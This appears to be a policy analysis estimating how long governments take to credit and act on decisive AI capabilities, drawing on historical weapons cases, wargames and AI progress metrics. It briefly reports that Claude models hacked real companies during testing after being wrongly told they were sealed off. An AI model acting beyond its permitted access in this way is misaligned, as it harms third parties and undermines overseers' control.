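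The officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding, because nobody had agreed in advance when a wave of AI-enabled attacks becomes a national crisis. They had no trustworthy way to assess the model themselves and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. They also had a political reason to hesitate, since acting against FlowGPT meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. Shamir and colleagues list thresholds agreed in advance and independent technical staff among the priorities that came out of the discussions. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, had also urged the US government to expand its AI expertise and keep playing out scenarios of AI-enabled cyberattacks.

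Real officials in 2026 insisted less on verification than the players did. They warned the banks about Claude Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, and in June, about a day after a warning from Amazon, they ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals. The government tests known to have affected a decision came later, while Anthropic was trying to get the controls lifted. Acting before verifying was sensible for a warning, which does little harm if it proves exaggerated, but it is harder to defend for an order that switched off two models. Players may have asked for more proof because some of their options risked war with China, or because asking for proof in a game causes no delay.

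### What the games cannot measure

The players get their facts from a script. In Robot Insurgency, between the two turns, the intelligence agencies work out what happened, so the players never have to decide how much evidence would be enough to blame an AI. They also know that RAND would not run a two-hour exercise about a false alarm. The Naval Consulting Board's examiners read some 110,000 letters, nearly all of them useless, and an official in that position would rightly start from a much lower probability that a claim was true. The players also do not have to notice the warning among a hundred other papers, which was the hard part before Pearl Harbor.

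The players were not typical officials either. Of the 50 players in the four runs of Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former members of the US government, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In one run every player was a current or former official, but in another, nine of the 12 were junior analysts. RAND looked mainly for people who worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it, so the players probably needed less persuading than a finance minister who had never thought about AGI.

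Nobody timed how long the players took to be convinced. A week of the story passes between turns during a briefing, and the published findings describe what groups discussed, so they can't show how many days recognition would take. The findings also depend on the analysts' interpretation, because notetakers recorded needs that players implied as well as those they stated. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs, which makes it harder to tell whether two groups differed because of their members or their materials.

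Other designs remove some of these limits. On 21 July 2026, members of two House of Representatives committees played the US government in an exercise at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government, according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*. This agent could react to the players' choices more flexibly than a prepared second turn. But the exercise was mainly about how to respond to Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure (DiMolfetta 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*), so it did not test how lawmakers would judge a doubtful claim.

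Smith and colleagues suggest running Robot Insurgency again with players who can analyse and attribute the attack quickly. Comparing them with the earlier groups would give some idea of how much verification changes decisions. To study belief, RAND could also ask each player to write down a probability before and after every briefing, and include games in which the company turns out to be wrong.

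## How long leaders would need before considering a decisive use of AI

RAND's games show what officials argue about, but nobody timed how long the players took to believe a claim, so an estimate has to start from cases with known dates. The table gives a date for each of the four stages where the records allow.

| Case | Claim arrives | Credited as real | Credited as decisive | Use considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
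| Atomic bomb, United States | 11 October 1939 | 9 October 1941 | 9 October 1941 | By September 1944 |
| Atomic bomb, Britain | About April 1940 | July or August 1941 | 30 August 1941 | By September 1944 |
| Atomic bomb, Soviet Union | September 1941 | Probably 1943 | August 1945 | Not known |
| Radar, Britain | 12 February 1935 | 4 March 1935 | Between 1937 and 1939 | July 1936 |
| Colossus, Britain | 1 March 1943 | February to May 1944 | No date | March 1943 |
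| Scaling of AI, United States | 2021 | By October 2022, among a few officials | No date | Not public |
| Claude Mythos, United States | Some weeks before 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Still disputed | 14 April 2026, for defence |
| Attack on lattice cryptography, United States | 30 November 2026 | By 3 December 2026 | Judged not decisive | Does not apply |

Officials in Washington took 729 days to accept that the atomic bomb was real, and officials in London took about 17 months. Officials took only 20 days to accept radar and a few weeks at most to accept Mythos. In these quicker cases, they or their experts could check the claim directly.

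The "decisive" column is much weaker, with firm dates only for the bomb. Officials planned how to use radar and Colossus before anyone had settled how much the machines would matter. They could do this because detecting bombers or reading messages is not a drastic act.

Leaders considered a decisive use in only one case. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in a memorandum at Hyde Park that they might use the bomb against Japan. This was almost three years after Roosevelt ordered urgent research, but ten months before anybody had a bomb to test. The interval therefore mostly reflects the time it took to build the weapon, and is weak evidence of how long leaders hesitate once persuaded.

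The table also leaves out Germany, whose government never believed the bomb would be decisive, and Perón's fusion reactor, which would be one of the quickest cases.

### An estimate for three situations

The ranges below are judgements, because there are too few cases to calculate them. Someone else looking at the same dates could reasonably halve or double most of them. The ranges assume that the country is at peace, that its government has some technical staff of its own, and that no other country has yet used the capability.

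| Situation | Claim to "real" | "Real" to "decisive" | "Decisive" to considering use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A capability officials can test, such as hacking | 1 day to 6 weeks | 3 to 9 months | 2 weeks to 2 months | About 4 to 12 months |
| A strategic effect that nobody can show without using it | 3 to 15 months | 0 to 12 months | 1 to 6 months | 4 to 33 months |
| A claim from a secret or distrusted developer | 6 to 24 months | 3 to 12 months | 1 to 6 months | 10 to 42 months |

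Single guesses would be about six months, fifteen months and two years, which are below the middle of each range because officials can work on two stages at once.

The evidence that the first stage is short for a testable capability comes from 2026. American officials assessed the lattice results in three days, and government testers spent 18 days on Fable 5, including the time Anthropic spent changing its safeguards. The second stage is slower because testing a model does not show what an attack would do to a defended country. The RAF needed about eight months of trials at Biggin Hill to learn that early warning would let fighters reach a bomber. American officials still disagreed about Mythos eight months after the warning to the banks.

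When nobody can demonstrate a strategic effect, officials are in the same position as the MAUD Committee, which had only calculations to rely on. An AI example is Mitre's "wonder weapon", a cyber strike that leaves an enemy unable to hit back. Testers could break into copies of the enemy's systems, but they could not be sure the copies were accurate. The MAUD Committee took fifteen months and the American Academy's final review took just under four, so the estimate is 3 to 15 months. The "decisive" stage can take no time, because officials who believe a strike would disarm an enemy already believe it would settle a war.

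Leaders would take longest to believe a claim about a model that their officials can't examine. Stalin's government had the MAUD findings for about a year before it set up even a small programme, and the Americans took almost four years to find out that there was no missile gap. Access to the model matters more than the developer's reputation. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and later let anyone download it. By 31 July, the American and British governments had jointly assessed it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. If a distrusted developer hands over its model, the shorter times in the table's first row apply from that day.

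All these times could shrink sharply after a shock. Stalin created his special committee 14 days after Hiroshima, after doing little for nearly four years. If another country visibly used an AI capability to win something important, leaders might pass through every remaining stage in a couple of weeks, but they would already have lost any advantage of going first.

### When a lead is long enough

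A government can use a lead only if

L > R + A + E

where R is the time leaders take to believe, A the time they take to authorise the use and E the time it takes to carry out. L is the time until a rival has either the same capability or a defence against it, whichever comes sooner.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, put the American lead over China at about six months in October 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). He credited the lead mostly to chips. He said China makes only about 4 percent as many as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40 percent. At the same event, Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a think tank on technological competition, called the race increasingly "neck and neck". Two weeks earlier, Volz and Metz (2026) had reported in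 *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* that Western experts generally estimated the lead at six months. Sullivan presumably knows those experts, so his figure adds little independent support.

The lead may be much shorter for particular skills. Moonshot released Kimi K3 only 37 days after Fable 5 first went on sale. Cain reports in *China has subverted the AI race* (2026) that independent evaluators ranked K3 third on a leading index, behind two American systems.

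A six-month lead could be long enough to fix flaws in payment software. Suppose a new model is good at finding these flaws, and officials want to fix them before a rival has a similar model. Government testers confirm the skill in one month. Agencies get their instructions in another month, which is about what the June 2026 order allowed. Engineers then spend three months on repairs, finishing with a month to spare. Officials can do all this without believing that the model is decisive.

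The actual events of 2026 left less time to spare, because the first report that CISA was scanning government code came 91 days after the warning to the banks. Adding three months for repairs brings the total to 181 days out of about 183.

Leaders might also threaten to use the same model for a strike that would disarm the rival. At the quickest end of the estimate, they would need four months to believe in such a strike and begin discussing it. If authorising the threat took two months and preparing the strike took two more, the total would be eight months, but the lead is only six. Two months for authorisation is optimistic, since Roosevelt's first securely dated approval of the bomb programme came 153 days after he ordered urgent research. For the plan to work, leaders would have to believe in a disarming strike in under two months, without a demonstration.

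Planners could save time by drafting the orders while leaders are still making up their minds. The condition then becomes L > max(R, A) + E, where max(R, A) is the longer of R and A. In the example, the right side comes to exactly six months, so there would still be no margin. But a rival that learned of the draft orders could reasonably conclude that an attack was coming.

The lead may also start to run out before the government hears anything, because the developer may not know what its model can do. After reviewing the records of 141,006 tests of its models, Anthropic reported on 30 July 2026 that Claude had hacked into real companies three times, first in April. Two of the three companies had not noticed, according to Cain. Anthropic had wrongly told the models that they were sealed off from the internet, so they treated the companies as part of the exercise. Roughly three months passed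 between the first hack and Anthropic's report, and a similar delay could use up half of a six-month lead before the first stage began.

### What a lag costs when models keep improving

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

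If the doubling time stays the same, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) over a lag of t months:

| Lag | Growth in time horizon | A 27-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 33 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 86 hours |
| 12 months | 10 times | 272 hours |
| 26 months (Roosevelt's 799 days) | 157 times | About 4,200 hours |

If an official takes three months to believe a briefing, the model it describes will be well behind the current ones by then. Her staff would have to update the briefing about every five weeks to keep it accurate to within 25 percent.

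Even people who follow AI for a living can find their forecasts out of date within weeks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR explains that on 14 January she expected the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks to be about 24 hours at the end of the year. The best model then managed about five hours. By 5 March, 50 days later, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and she thought her forecast much too conservative. A minister who read the January forecast in March could not have known from it that Cotra had already abandoned it.

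An out-of-date briefing tends to understate what AI can do. If a model could break into a bank's network in April, later models can presumably do so too, and an official who believes it in July is still right. But a judgement that a capability is not good enough can become wrong as models improve. In the spring of 2026 the best model could take over a small, weakly defended test network. Anyone who decided on that evidence that AI posed no threat to a well-hardened network was wrong by December. Governments should therefore put a review date on every decision to wait.

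At this rate, the AI of a rival six months behind can do tasks about a third as long as the leader's can. That might matter enormously if an important task is too long for the rival's AI but not for the leader's, and otherwise it might matter very little. If progress sped up so that horizons doubled every 1.8 months, the rival's AI could do tasks only a tenth as long.

### The limits of extrapolating

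The doubling time is one of the better-supported numbers here. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. If the November figure is as reliable, time horizons would grow by a factor of between 8 and 13 during a twelve-month lag. The horizons themselves were less reliable, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, equivalent to more than four months of progress.

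Horizons are also getting harder to measure. Cotra's 12-hour figure in March had a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. That range covers about thirteen months of progress at the November rate, so no one could have told an official in March precisely how good the best model was.

Equal multiples of task length may not be equally hard to achieve, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly the same difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range difficulty rises fairly steadily, so his result casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on the recent part. But few of METR's tasks are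 close to 272 hours long, so nobody knows yet whether difficulty keeps rising steadily at that length.

The pace could slow or increase. From 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled a little less than twice a year, and at that rate a twelve-month lag would mean less than a fourfold difference in horizons. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research was probably the main reason.

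Ramez Naam objects, more basically, that benchmarks show little about real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures that Google and OpenAI have published about their own staff's use of AI, with OpenAI's taken from *Research acceleration* (2026). Extrapolating from benchmarks, Naam estimates that the best model on 1 September had a horizon of 26.7 hours, meaning it could complete tasks of that length 80 percent of the time. OpenAI's central estimate for its own work was about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter, and it grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

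The gap is too large to ignore, though Naam reconstructed the 26.7 hours himself from a different index. He also had no comparable data from Anthropic, whose models may be ahead. The right measure depends on what an official is worried about. An attacker can try a hundred times and needs to succeed only once, so a model that works half the time is dangerous. An army that wants to hand its logistics to a model needs it to work nearly always, so Naam's figures are the better guide there.

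None of these metrics directly measures strategic importance. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a tenfold longer time horizon does not make a capability ten times as likely to be decisive.

### What shortens the lag and what lengthens it

Cheap tests do the most to shorten the time leaders need. They help more when officials are already worried, as some in Washington were by the autumn of 2026. The official who started out 1 percent confident needed six reports to pass 80 percent, but one who starts at 25 percent needs three. With a report every two months, that saves six months. A single test with a likelihood ratio of 100 would take the worried official to 97 percent. Her higher starting confidence also makes her quicker to believe false claims.

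Governments now employ people who can run such tests. In August the White House also called in the leading laboratories to review its voluntary testing framework, which could let the first stage start before the public knows a model exists.

Leaders can take longer to accept evidence from an interested source, even when an outside expert has checked it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that progress there had roughly doubled. METR had unusually good access to the company, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version. It took out most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it did not want to help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on the missing material, much of which had more than one plausible interpretation.

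An official has much more reason to trust METR's word than Anthropic's alone, since METR saw the evidence and has less to gain, but she still can't check the reasoning. A government could probably get the unredacted version under secrecy rules, and asking for it would be one of the easiest ways to shorten the lag.

Advisers who disagree may still disagree after a long discussion. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a workshop in which six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy estimated the chance of a government-led AI project. They read one another's reasons, looked at historical data and argued for much of a three-hour session, but their final estimates stayed very close to their first ones, with an R² of 0.9. If people with no departments to defend barely changed their estimates, Sacks and Bessent were unlikely to persuade each other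 in a meeting. A leader whose advisers are split should spend the time getting evidence that both sides agree would count.

Leaders also need more certainty to take a drastic step than to take a precaution. In the earlier example, the official could not issue the ultimatum until ten months after funding the research.

Officials with access to a model can probably now recognize that an AI capability is real within weeks, but the time they need to recognize that it is decisive has not fallen comparably. Tests help only a little with that second question, nobody has agreed what would count as an answer, and it is the question on which the advisers disagree. Most of the delay before a decisive use would now come from settling it.

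### If there is no decisive moment

The estimate assumes that leaders will have something definite to recognise, and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts they will. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that AI far beyond human ability will arrive through "a thousand incremental steps", unevenly across fields, and that many of its benefits will take years to turn into real advantages. He is answering a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who expect rival states to sabotage any project that gets close to dominance. Mazarr objects that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack, and that two governments each trying to spot the critical moment in the other's programme would be in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

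If he is right, leaders won't be able to tell when AI becomes decisive, though historians may be able to later. Computers spread this way, as officials adopted them for one task after another. A government that plans to act when the decisive moment comes could then wait through the whole transition. This would do less harm than it sounds if no single capability ever gives one country the chance to impose its will, because the government would not have missed a chance to use AI decisively.

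Hacking is the best counterexample, because AI can gain skill in it quite suddenly. Mythos Preview's hacking ability surprised people who follow AI closely, and its release alone prompted an emergency meeting at the Treasury. Mazarr allows that a single clear threshold could still emerge and change how both governments behave. But the gradual change he describes seems more likely for most of what AI does, with occasional jumps in areas where a computer can check the result.

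It is also uncertain whether an early lead would last. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026) models two competing economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, adoption and hardware. In the model, better AI is used more widely, which helps developers improve it further, and the profits pay for more hardware. But technology also leaks to the follower, and new hardware takes time to build. Across thousands of simulations with different assumptions, these leaks and delays sometimes let the follower catch up, while in other runs a modest early lead grew into extreme dominance, in some cases without self-improving AI.

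A slow government is in most trouble when its country is behind. In the simulations, the follower gains far more by acting while the gap is small, and it can do little once a self-improving AI has taken off. A leader that moves fast risks taking drastic steps to exploit a lead that would have faded anyway. Sytsma suggests tracking how fast each country is putting AI to use and investing in hardware, to spot when a closing gap starts to widen, and warns that the time for action may be shorter than normal policy cycles. The model assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that nobody loses control of it, so its results are possibilities and don't show which one the United States and China are in.

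### If the government built the system itself

A government that ran its own AI project would not have to wait for a company to inform it. The workshop's participants were asked to assume that, by the end of 2035, someone in the United States builds the first AI system that makes research on AI algorithms go ten times as fast. They gave a 34 percent chance that a government-led project would build it. They counted a project as government-led only if the government decided when training started and stopped, and if it ended up with the model.

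The participants were unsure how likely a government-led project was, and their average 90 percent confidence interval ran from 11 to 61 percent. The professional forecasters' average estimate was 28 percent and the policy experts' was 40 percent. The participants thought a consortium of laboratories was the most likely form, at 14 percent, followed by a single contractor at 9 percent. They gave a government laboratory and nationalisation 4 percent each, and legal compulsion 3 percent. They also estimated a 46 percent chance that a government-led project would be under military or intelligence control, which makes the overall chance of such a project about 16 percent.

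Historical cases suggested a higher figure. The organisers classified 35 American innovations and found that the government led 78 percent of the megaprojects and 57 percent of the technologies with both civilian and military uses, but only 23 percent of earlier AI developments. With equal weight on every category, their model gave 59 percent. Participants gave a lower figure partly because they expected officials to act late. Four of them thought such a system might arrive within a few years, before the government could organise a project. One said the system might not look impressive from outside, so officials might wait for something more striking. The workshop quoted a 2025 forecast as current, so it probably took place before Mythos, and the participants might answer differently now.

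A government AI project would nearly remove the lag between a capability existing and the government knowing about it. The officials in charge would see test results the same day and would not need to wonder whether a company was exaggerating to attract investors. But the government would first have to believe in AI strongly enough to start the project, so part of the lag would just come earlier.

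Secrecy would bring back some of the other causes of delay. Roosevelt kept discussion of bomb policy to six people, and a similar rule would leave most departments as ignorant of an AI project as the labour ministries were of Bletchley Park. The project's managers would also have a stake in what they told the government, as Livermore's did with the X-ray laser, so leaders would still need testers who did not work for the project.

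A project would not help prove that a capability was decisive, because that depends on the rival and on the armed forces. Leaders might even be more inclined to assume it was decisive after spending so much on the project.

The workshop's organisers gave an example of a less demanding arrangement that their definition also excludes, in which the White House gets a daily report on a leading company's training run and the president can stop the run. Officials would learn of a new capability almost as early as if the government owned the project, and they could set up this arrangement without first believing that AI will be decisive.
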